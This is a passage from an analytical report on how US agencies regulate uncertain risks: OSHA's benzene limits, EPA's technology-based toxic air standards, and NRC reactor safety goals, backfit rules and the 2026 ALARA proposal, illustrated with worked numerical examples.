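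OSHA tried again that year, and this time its limit survived. The agency estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 per 1,000 at 1 ppm, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set an average limit of 1 ppm over eight hours and a short-term limit of 5 ppm, in force from December.

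The risk remaining at 1 ppm was ten times the one in a thousand that Stevens had offered as plausibly significant. NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm, but OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it did not think industry could feasibly go lower, so the limit again rested on a judgement about technology and cost. The risk estimate gave OSHA the power to act and showed how much danger remained, but OSHA set the same limit it had chosen without the estimate.

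The new estimates partly support both Stevens and Marshall in their factual dispute. OSHA could quantify the risk well enough to defend a rule, as Stevens had suspected. But it did so only after years of further research, using reconstructed exposures and assumptions about the shape of the dose-response curve, and both the delay and the assumptions support Marshall's side.

### The price of nine years

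Researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine estimated how many deaths the delay would cause. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* combined the number of exposed workers with dose-response data from three studies to estimate that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. An estimated 9,600 workers had breathed between 1 and 10 ppm. Another 370 had breathed more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited, so better enforcement might have prevented some of the deaths.

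OSHA's original cost estimates imply a total of about $770 million over those ten years. The table divides that total by different estimates of the deaths prevented, and generously assumes that the 1978 rule would have prevented every death in the Mount Sinai range.

| Estimate of deaths prevented over ten years | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Industry witness, at most 3.3 | at least $230 million |
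| Mount Sinai, low end, 30 | $26 million |
| Mount Sinai, high end, 490 | $1.6 million |

A regulator who saw only the first row of the table might have dropped the rule, while one who saw only the last row would have rushed to enforce it. The measure was worth having because the case for the rule depended heavily on it. But workers were breathing benzene while researchers developed the measure, and even the better estimates differed by a factor of 16.

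OSHA took seven years to replace the rule, and the need to make the finding the Supreme Court required explains only part of that delay. When the United Steelworkers took their complaint about benzene to court in 1986, the D.C. Circuit described it as undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks (*In re United Steelworkers of America*). OSHA issued the new limit more than a year later.

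### One substance at a time

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for 428 substances with a single rule. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). The court allowed OSHA to handle many substances in one proceeding but required separate evidence to support each limit. For most of the chemicals, OSHA had described the possible illnesses and picked a lower limit without estimating how much risk workers faced at existing levels. It had also failed to show properly that the affected industries could feasibly meet the limits.

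After the ruling, OSHA went back to the limits it had before 1989, most of which dated from 1971. Congress had let the agency adopt existing consensus standards in its first two years unless it found that they would not improve safety. OSHA could therefore adopt an old limit without proving a significant risk, but had to prove one to tighten the limit later. This difference favours the existing limit, even if nobody ever measured the risk it permits.

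In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 58 significant health and safety standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. At about two standards a year, OSHA would need more than two centuries to set standards for 428 chemicals one by one. The GAO attributed the slow pace to additional procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding standard of judicial review. The significant-risk finding is part of what courts review, but these figures do not show how much it affects the pace.

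The test still lets OSHA act on good evidence. *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) cut the limit for that chemical from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm, based on animal and human data. Cases are harder when a danger is plausible but data are limited. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in textile mills, but in 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. According to a Justice Department brief, the experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance to protect susceptible workers and gather the missing evidence. OSHA required the surveillance but set no exposure limit for the oil mills.

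That was a sensible use of the monitoring Stevens had allowed. Surveillance costs less than rebuilding a factory, and it can supply the measure needed for a later limit. It works best when the harm appears gradually and doctors can detect it early. It would have been a poor substitute for an exposure limit if the first sign of harm had been a fatal cancer twenty years later.

OSHA got some benefit from the requirement. It had to abandon a policy that treated every carcinogen alike at any dose, and in its second benzene rule it told workers how much danger remained. But OSHA must also prepare evidence for each substance separately, and opponents have another finding to attack. An exposure limit can become badly outdated while this goes on. The benzene limit is still 1 ppm, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Revising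 the Benzene Threshold Exposure Limit* (2022) reported that a professional body of industrial hygienists had proposed a limit of 0.02 ppm that year. One can accept Stevens's first step and still think that OSHA should have been able to group similar chemicals or use cruder estimates when revising old limits.

### A rule about one statute

Stevens derived the requirement to find a significant risk from the 1970 Act's definition of a standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, also presented it as a condition that the Act places on OSHA. No general principle of American law obliges every agency to find a significant risk before it regulates. Marshall noted that Congress could reverse the decision by amending the Act, although he thought it unfair that workers should have to win the same political fight twice.

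Congress has written other statutes differently. Stevens cited the federal pesticide law, under which manufacturers must show that their products remain safe. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency bases many limits on toxic air pollutants on what the best existing plants achieve, without first finding that the emissions pose a significant risk. OSHA lost in 1980 because it had used a similar method under a statute that, in the view of five justices, did not validly authorise that method.

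## US toxic air pollution rules set by the best existing technology

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA originally had to put health first when limiting toxic air pollutants, and it set limits for only seven in twenty years. In 1990, Congress gave the EPA the power, in the same section, to base limits on the best existing technology.

### An ample margin of safety

Under the 1970 version, an air pollutant was hazardous if it could reasonably be expected to increase deaths or serious illness. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had to set a limit or find that the pollutant was not hazardous. The limit had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", a requirement that did not mention cost.

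A regulator can follow that instruction for a poison with a known safe dose. If nobody falls ill below 10 ppm, a limit of 2 ppm leaves an ample margin. But nearly all the pollutants the EPA considered were carcinogens, and scientists could not identify a safe dose for them. Read literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions. The EPA concluded in 1979 that such a rule would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, the smelting of almost any metal and the sale of petrol. Officials therefore had good reason not to list a carcinogen, because listing it might have forced them to close an industry.

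By 1990 the EPA had listed asbestos, benzene, beryllium, coke oven emissions, inorganic arsenic, mercury, radionuclides and vinyl chloride, and had set limits for all but coke oven emissions. The legal survey *Hazardous Air Pollutants* calls the agency's method of analysing risks slow and expensive. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blame a basic dispute over which factors the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. Meanwhile, American industry was releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

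The dispute reached court over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. In 1976 the EPA estimated that emissions from uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. It set a limit that plants could meet with the best available control technology, and expected this to cut emissions by 95% and cancers by at least as much, leaving at most about one cancer a year. The EPA had named the harm and roughly measured it, but it never decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

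After an environmental group sued, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a stricter limit in 1977. It took no final action for more than seven years and then withdrew the proposal, partly because no technology had reliably achieved lower emissions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal, arguing that the EPA had to require zero emissions of a carcinogen with no known safe dose. The EPA replied that requiring the best available technology was enough if the cost of closing the industry would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

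Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full D.C. Circuit, rejected both positions. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987) required the EPA to decide first what level of emissions was "safe", considering only health. Following the Supreme Court's benzene ruling, Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. The EPA could rely on expert judgement without certainty, but if it found no acceptable level, it had to require zero emissions. In a second step, it could lower the limit further to provide the ample margin of safety, and only then could it consider cost and technology.

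At the hearing, the EPA's lawyer had said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 ppm, the agency could set a limit of 99 ppm when going lower would cost too much. Bork thought that setting limits this way, without first deciding what level was safe, turned a law about health into a law about technology. But he also distrusted precise estimates of small risks. Scientists often make these estimates by extending a straight line down from the effects of high doses, and Bork observed that this method gives a risk for even the smallest dose, whether or not there is evidence of one.

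The ruling forced the EPA to choose an acceptable level of risk. Travis (1988) describes four levels the agency proposed for benzene, the first carcinogen it regulated after the decision. In 1989, after nearly two decades of searching for a workable method, the EPA settled on a policy for cancer risks. It would presume that a lifetime risk of up to about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, then weigh costs while trying to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

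### A list, a deadline and the best plants

In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 hazardous pollutants into the statute, so the EPA no longer had to make a case for each one. The current U.S. Code lets anyone petition to change the list. To remove a substance, the EPA must have enough data to conclude that its emissions cannot reasonably be expected to harm people or the environment. It removed caprolactam on that basis in 1996, according to *Air Toxics*, a Congressional Research Service report. A listed substance that nobody has studied therefore stays on the list. Under the workplace law, by contrast, a lack of evidence leaves the old, looser limit in place.

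Next, the EPA had to list the industries that released these pollutants. The main rules apply to "major sources", which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Congress gave the EPA two years to set limits for the first 40 categories of source and ten years to cover them all. Companies could not challenge the listing of their industry in court until the EPA issued a limit for it.

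Each limit must require the greatest reduction that the EPA considers achievable, taking cost into account. Congress also set a minimum strictness, called the floor. For existing plants, the floor is the average performance of the best 12% of plants for which the EPA has emissions information, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can set a limit stricter than the floor if the cost is reasonable, but it cannot use cost to justify a weaker one.

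The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, explains that the EPA considers the cost of controls but does not have to show that the benefits exceed that cost. The EPA has said that it does not consider health risks when it sets these technology-based limits. The statute makes one exception, allowing the agency to consider a safe dose if scientists have established one.

### Fifty plants and their best six

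In an invented industry, 50 plants of equal size make a resin and release a listed carcinogen. The EPA measures how many grams each plant emits per tonne of resin. Twelve per cent of 50 is six, and the best six plants emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams. These figures add up to 24, so the average is 4 grams per tonne. That is the floor for existing plants, and the floor for a new plant is 2 grams. (In practice the EPA also allows for variation in a plant's emissions from one test to another.)

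Only four of the 50 plants already meet the limit, so two of the best six have to improve. If the other 44 plants emit 20 grams on average, the industry average is about 18 grams. Once every plant above the limit cuts its emissions to 4 grams, the average falls by 78%, to just under 4 grams.

Regulators can calculate the floor without knowing how many cancers the resin plants cause. It would be the same if the chemical were ten times as potent, or harmless. But if the best six plants had been less careful and averaged 12 grams, the floor would be 12, however many people lived nearby. In a small industry, the "best" plants may not be very good, because the calculation uses five plants even when there are only eight.

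The EPA still has to measure emissions. If it had data for only 25 of the resin plants, it would average the emissions of the cleanest three of those. But inspectors can sample a chimney in days, far less than the decades it may take doctors to trace a cancer to it.

### The risk that remains

Congress kept the old health test but postponed it. Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, the EPA must decide whether the industry needs a stricter one to provide an ample margin of safety. For a carcinogen, the statute requires the EPA to issue further standards if the person most exposed to a plant's emissions still faces an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

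Suppose the most exposed neighbour of a resin plant had a lifetime risk of 50 in a million when the plant emitted 20 grams. If risk is proportional to emissions, it falls to 10 in a million at 4 grams, which is still ten times the trigger of one in a million. To reach the trigger, the plant would have to cut its emissions to 0.4 grams, far less than any plant in the industry achieves.

Environmental groups argued that the statute required that reduction. The D.C. Circuit (2008) disagreed in a case about chemical plants and let the EPA keep its existing limits. The one-in-a-million trigger obliges the agency to set a standard under the health provision, but that standard only has to meet the 1989 policy, which Congress had preserved in the statute. Under that policy, the upper bound of acceptable risk is roughly one in 10,000. For the resin plants, the EPA could therefore find 10 in a million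 acceptable, decide that better filters would cost too much and leave the limit at 4 grams.

The risk review made more difference when scientists changed their estimate of a harm. In 2016 the EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used in chemical manufacturing and to sterilise medical equipment, was a far more potent carcinogen than it had thought. The technology-based limits did not depend on potency, so they did not change. In 2024 the agency reviewed the risk from chemical plants again, found it unacceptable and tightened the limits. The agency chose to do this second review; the statute requires a review of technology at least every eight years but only one review of the remaining risk.

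Ross and Asher (2012) argue in *Dangerous Air Apparent* that the EPA mostly ignores people's actual exposure when it imposes controls, then assesses the remaining risk only years later. A neighbourhood surrounded by several plants may stay dangerous even if each plant matches the best in its industry. But the alternative in practice had been the system before 1990, under which most of these pollutants had no federal limit.

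The effect on emissions appears to have been large. The EPA expected the new standards, when fully in force, to remove nearly 1.5 million tons of toxic pollutants a year, almost 15 times what it had achieved in the previous two decades. That is more than its earlier figure for total emissions, 2.7 billion pounds (1.35 million tons), so the earlier figure must have missed many sources. The agency later reported that national emissions of air toxics fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. But that figure includes reductions from cleaner vehicles and state programmes, and it counts tons of pollution, which is a poor guide to how many cancers the rules prevented. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA fell behind the schedule set in 1990, though it worked much faster than before.

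### Wasted money or rules that get made

The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart criticized technology-based rules in 1985, before Congress extended them to so many pollutants. They objected mainly to uniform limits. Two resin plants might pay the same price for a filter, though one has ten neighbours in a desert and the other has 10,000 in a city. If the filter cuts each neighbour's lifetime risk of cancer by 40 in a million, it prevents 0.4 expected cancers in the city and 0.0004 in the desert. A regulator who had measured the harm could have directed the money to the city, where it would prevent a thousand times as many cancers.

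Costs also vary among plants. In a 1988 version of *Reforming Environmental Law*, Ackerman and Stewart reviewed twelve studies of air pollution control. Seven found that traditional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way to reach the same goal, four found it about 75% more expensive, and one found a difference of only 7%. They estimated that even a one-third saving would free more than $15 billion a year. They proposed letting firms trade pollution permits, so that those with the lowest costs would cut the most. Trading is less attractive for carcinogens with local effects, since a city plant might buy permits from a desert plant.

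They also argued that such rules spread existing technology without strongly encouraging better technology. A resin plant that emits 4 grams gains nothing under the rule by cutting to 3, and doing so may even help the EPA tighten the limit at the next review. But a company that sells filters has a strong incentive to invent a better one if the EPA might then require it.

Shortly before Ackerman and Stewart's original article appeared, another law professor, Howard Latin, defended uniform standards against earlier critics. In *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985), he objected to comparing actual rules with an ideal system that no agency could run. A regulator who tailors each limit to local costs and harms needs far more information, and opponents can dispute every additional estimate. Latin thought uniform standards were cheaper to write, more predictable and more likely to survive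 in court. In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), Wagner argued that they are also easier to enforce, apply evenly to competitors, adapt well to new technology and can encourage innovation.

The history of section 112 supports Latin and Wagner on the first point, because the EPA issued far more rules once it no longer had to decide beforehand what was safe. Their claim about courts is weaker. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (Blais and Wagner 2008) cites research showing that industry challenged the EPA's early technology-based limits on water pollution in 250 lawsuits, and that judges struck down the limits in many cases. The D.C. Circuit also threw out the toxic air limits for brick kilns in 2007 because the EPA had not based the floors on what the best kilns achieved, and the agency took until 2015 to replace them. These lawsuits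 concerned engineering and averages, which an agency can correct with better data from factories, but the delay in replacing the kiln limits was as long as OSHA's after the benzene case.

Wagner's later work also qualifies her claim about adaptability. She and Lynn Blais examined the technology-based limits for water pollution and for new sources of ordinary air pollution over about thirty years and found that the EPA seldom revised them. Firms that have bought equipment resist change, and the public loses interest once a rule exists. The study did not cover the toxic air limits, which were too recent. Those limits have a firmer review deadline, but it does not remove the resistance. A limit based on the best technology of 1995 will gradually become outdated unless the EPA recalculates it.

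### Power plants and the return of cost

In 1990, Congress required the EPA to study the danger to public health and find regulation "appropriate and necessary" before it could regulate toxic emissions from power stations that burn coal or oil. The EPA no longer had to make such a threshold finding for other industries.

The EPA made the finding and in 2012 issued limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. It refused to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate, saying it would do so when setting the limits. It estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of lower toxic emissions that it could put a dollar value on were only $4 million to $6 million a year. However, the same equipment would also reduce fine particles, with benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

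In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA. Antonin Scalia wrote that regulation could hardly be "appropriate" if it did much more harm than good, so the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. The Court did not require a formal analysis that put a dollar value on every benefit. Elena Kagan, dissenting, wrote that the EPA had considered cost repeatedly at later stages, and that a minimum standard based on what the best plants already achieved was evidence that companies could afford it.

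The low estimate for toxic emissions included only effects that economists could measure. It covered lost IQ points among children whose families ate freshwater fish caught for recreation, but left out most other effects of mercury and the other pollutants. Scalia's reading still fits the word "appropriate", and the EPA could comply without completing the missing measurements. The agency considered cost and made the finding again in 2016, reversed it in 2020, and restored it in 2023. The limits stayed in force throughout, and by then most of the money for equipment had been spent.

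In 2024 the EPA tightened the power-plant limits. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from the new requirements for two years, under a clause that allows exemptions when the technology is unavailable and national security is at stake. In July he gave similar exemptions to chemical plants covered by the ethylene oxide rule. Early in 2026 the EPA repealed its 2024 changes for power plants, which left the 2012 limits in place.

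In June 2025 Congress also cancelled a rule that kept some large polluters under the strict limits even after they cut their emissions below the major-source threshold. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate has since refused to take up a resolution against the repeal of a toxic-air rule. Other bills would add substances to the list, remove exemptions for oil and gas, or stop citizens from suing to enforce section 112. None of these efforts has changed the requirement that the EPA base its minimum limits on what the best plants achieve. A June 2026 copy of the section, the U.S. Code's *Hazardous air pollutants*, lists no amendment after 1999.

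## Nuclear reactor safety rules and the numerical goals that followed

The EPA could measure a factory's emissions on any working day. A reactor releases very little in decades of normal running, and its neighbours mainly fear a rare accident that could kill many of them. When American power companies began ordering large reactors in the 1960s, the government had almost no accident record to learn from and had to license the plants before anyone could say how likely a disaster was.

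### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows a reactor to operate only if it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but does not define the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) applied this standard until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit called adequate protection "not a self-defining concept" and left the NRC to decide which precautions it requires. Jamali (2015) was still looking for a practical definition for the Energy Department's nuclear facilities, and hoped to build one from NRC precedents.

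In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory could estimate the harm from a major reactor accident but could not calculate its probability. It estimated that a very large release near a city might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The experts it consulted gave guesses of the probability ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per year for each reactor.

The AEC therefore relied on engineering rules that started from postulated accidents. An applicant had to assume, for example, that the largest cooling pipe snapped in two, that the plant lost its outside power supply, and that one piece of emergency equipment failed. The applicant then had to show by calculation that the remaining equipment would keep the fuel cool enough. From 1973, the metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F, because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and can shatter.

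Besides these calculations, reactor safety relied on a series of physical barriers, an approach the NRC calls defence in depth. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the cooling system. An engineer can tell that a second pump or a thicker wall makes a release less likely without knowing how likely it was already. But someone still had to decide which accidents were credible enough to go on the list.

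Emergency cooling systems were also unproven. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water escaped through the simulated pipe break before it could cool the core. The AEC issued interim criteria for these systems and let existing plants run. Opponents asked it to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, and it refused. The court upheld the refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The D.C. Circuit (1975) described the AEC's general design criteria as "engineering goals rather than precise tests". The lack of a definition thus helped the industry too, because opponents could not close a plant just by showing that nobody had measured its safety. In December 1978 engineers finally ran a large pipe-break test on a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than their models had predicted.

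### Estimating an accident nobody has seen

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident, such as a reactor meltdown, into more common failures. Pumps fail to start and valves stick often enough for engineers to count these failures. An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works.

Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The reactor has two emergency pumps, and either can cool the core alone. Each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the yearly probability of core damage from a broken pipe is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. If the containment then fails one time in ten, the yearly probability of a large release is one in 100 million.

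But the pumps may share a weakness, such as a bad batch of switches. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 900. The table shows how often each outcome would occur, on average, in a billion years of operation.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Independent pump failures | A tenth of failures disable both pumps |
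|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works and the core survives | 999,900 | 998,900 |
| Both pumps fail, but the containment holds | 90 | 970 |
| Both pumps fail and the containment fails | 10 | 110 |

A modest change in one assumption makes a large release eleven times as likely, even though the record for a single pump is the same. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that the problem occurs in practice. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that served several safety systems, including the emergency cooling of one reactor. Operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water.

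A full assessment repeats this exercise for many kinds of initial failure and adds up the results. Analysts then model how radiation would spread, how quickly people would leave and how many would die. The method cannot include a failure that nobody has thought of, and it needs rough assumptions about what operators do under stress.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first assessment on this scale. The government published his team's Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, when more than fifty commercial reactors were running. The team analysed two plants in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of one in 3,000. It expected most melts to kill few people or none, because the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity.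 According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteor.

Critics attacked that comparison, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The Lewis group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were scarce, the treatment of failures with a shared cause was weak, and outsiders had trouble following the calculations. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

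Two months later, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than from a chest X-ray.

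By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2% under Rasmussen's central estimate and about 12% under his upper bound, so one accident cast doubt on the central estimate but could not refute it. The accident was stronger evidence against the old list of postulated accidents, which had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island.

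### One-tenth of one per cent

According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the presidential commission that investigated the accident also prompted the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. In 1986, after years of argument, the NRC adopted two general goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways of generating electricity.

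Two numerical targets made these goals more specific. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many in the industry had wanted 1% instead.

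About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal implies a yearly limit of five in 10 million. About two in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second limit is two in a million. Among 100,000 neighbours, about 200 of whom die of cancer every year, a plant could meet the second goal while causing one more death every five years, an increase too small to detect in the statistics.

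The NRC therefore needed a figure more directly tied to the reactor. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. If one in ten of these accidents led to a large early release, the chance of such a release would be one in 100,000 per reactor each year. A plant would then meet the prompt-death goal as long as a typical neighbour's chance of dying in the release was less than one in twenty.

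None of these figures is a legal limit, and a plant that meets them must still comply with the engineering rules. The NRC said its policy statement was "not a regulation", but the statement shaped the guidelines for deciding when to order changes to existing plants. The goals leave out environmental damage. In 2011 the accident at Fukushima in Japan drove more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so most of that harm would not count under the first American measure.

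### When the NRC may consider cost

The guidelines mattered because the NRC often wanted to improve reactors it had already licensed, a change known as a backfit. A 1970 rule allowed the agency to order a backfit if it would give "substantial, additional protection", but did not require it to compare the benefit with the cost. The NRC added that requirement in 1985 and listed nine factors to consider, including the change in risk to the public and the cost of shutting the plant during the work. The rule made exceptions for backfits needed for adequate protection, but the NRC said it would still weigh costs whenever it revised its view of what was adequate.

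The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could never consider cost when it ordered a backfit, a change to an existing plant. In 1987, the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim but also struck down the NRC's backfit rule. The court held that the NRC must first decide what adequate protection requires, which need not be zero risk, and impose it on every plant regardless of cost. The NRC may then require further safety measures, and for these it may compare costs with benefits as strictly as it likes.

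Suppose a new valve costs $20 million and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from one in 20,000 to one in 40,000. Over 30 years, the expected saving is $7.5 million. If the valve is necessary for adequate protection, the plant must install it anyway. If it goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC should reject it because it costs more than it is expected to save. But if the true probability is ten times higher, the saving is $75 million and the valve is worth its cost. Estimates can easily be wrong by that much. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, and later reduced the difference to a factor of two.

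Whether the NRC may consider cost therefore depends on whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection or an extra, and the court did not say how to tell the two apart. In 1988 the NRC rewrote its rule to exclude cost from any decision about what is adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, demanding "objective criteria" for telling necessary measures from extra ones. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without such criteria, although it allowed for later challenges to the way the NRC applied it. A commissioner who thinks a measure is too expensive can still classify it as an extra, and without a numerical definition of adequate protection, it is hard to prove that cost influenced the choice.

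### Whether the early rules were worth their cost

Supporters of setting technical standards before defining a measure of harm can cite the containment at Three Mile Island. Its designers had planned for a large pipe break, but it also held in an accident they had not planned for. No American power reactor has suffered serious core damage since, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the probability of such damage were one in 1,000 per reactor per year, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 1%, so reactors are almost certainly safer than that. But this record is not enough to establish that they meet the NRC's benchmark, because the chance of seeing no such damage would be 64% at a yearly probability of one in 10,000 and 96% at one in 100,000.

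The early rules deserve only part of the credit for those years. After 1979 the NRC ordered better instruments and training, and in 1988 it required plants to be able to withstand a loss of all their alternating-current power, a danger that analysts had singled out in risk assessments. Owners also had a financial reason to prevent accidents, because they had seen one ruin an expensive plant in a morning.

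The cost of building an American reactor rose severalfold between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders. Safety rules were one cause, along with high interest rates, poor management and weak demand for electricity. Their share is hard to establish because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept poor records of what it asked for. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that NRC staff had made utilities accept changes as a condition of approval without a detailed analysis of the costs or benefits. Some of these changes did not improve safety. An NRC task force said in 1985 that earlier backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants more dangerous.

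Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was neglecting old plants that needed improvement. Both complaints could be true, because an agency that cannot estimate how much each change reduces risk may order a useless change at a new plant and miss an urgent one at an old plant.

By design, adequate protection also leaves out the harm from coal smoke if a coal plant is built instead of an expensive reactor. The AEC considered this sort of comparison in 1973 and rejected it, reasoning that people's need for electricity does not make a nuclear plant safer. That is true, but a country choosing between power stations also has to count the deaths from coal.

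On balance, the early rules were a reasonable start, because the possible harm was enormous and engineers understood how radioactivity would escape well enough to block it. The case for continuing without estimates weakened with each added requirement, because the most obvious precautions were already in place and the NRC had to choose among the rest, which even a disputed estimate would have helped it rank.

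### Radiation limits and licensing after May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It asked the NRC to reconsider two ideas about radiation and to consider fixed limits instead. The first is the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from the smallest dose. The second is the rule that exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which obliges operators to keep doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can.

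The current yearly limits are 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem (100 millirems) for a member of the public. Americans receive about 620 millirems a year from nature and medicine, and living within a few miles of a nuclear plant adds 0.1 millirem, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). The magazine describes an Idaho National Laboratory report that found no consistent evidence of harm below 10 rem received slowly. The laboratory's researchers would raise the public limit to 0.5 rem and keep the workers' limit at 5 rem.

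Comparing cancer rates in exposed and unexposed people cannot show that small doses are harmless. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while about 40 in 100 get it from other causes. By ordinary statistical standards, a study would need roughly 38,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones to detect that difference. The linear model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, predicts one extra cancer in 10,000 people at 0.1 rem, and a study would need nearly 400 million people in each group to detect it.

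The NRC kept the linear model, concluding that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is definitely safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains. But on 15 July 2026 it proposed to abolish ALARA and rely on the existing limits, with stricter precautions as workers' doses approach them. Some workers could exceed the usual limit in special circumstances. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and to drive as slowly as they reasonably can. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose their incentive to maintain protective practices. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports both views and says the rule could take effect early in 2027.

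Nieh is right that ALARA is vague, but the limit alone permits far more risk than reactors now impose. If about half of the predicted cancers are fatal, a year at the public limit carries a fatal cancer risk of about five in 100,000, or 25 times the figure implied by the 1986 cancer goal. Actual doses are about a thousandth of the limit. The public will lose little if doses stay that low without ALARA, and the NRC could check whether they do by continuing to measure them.

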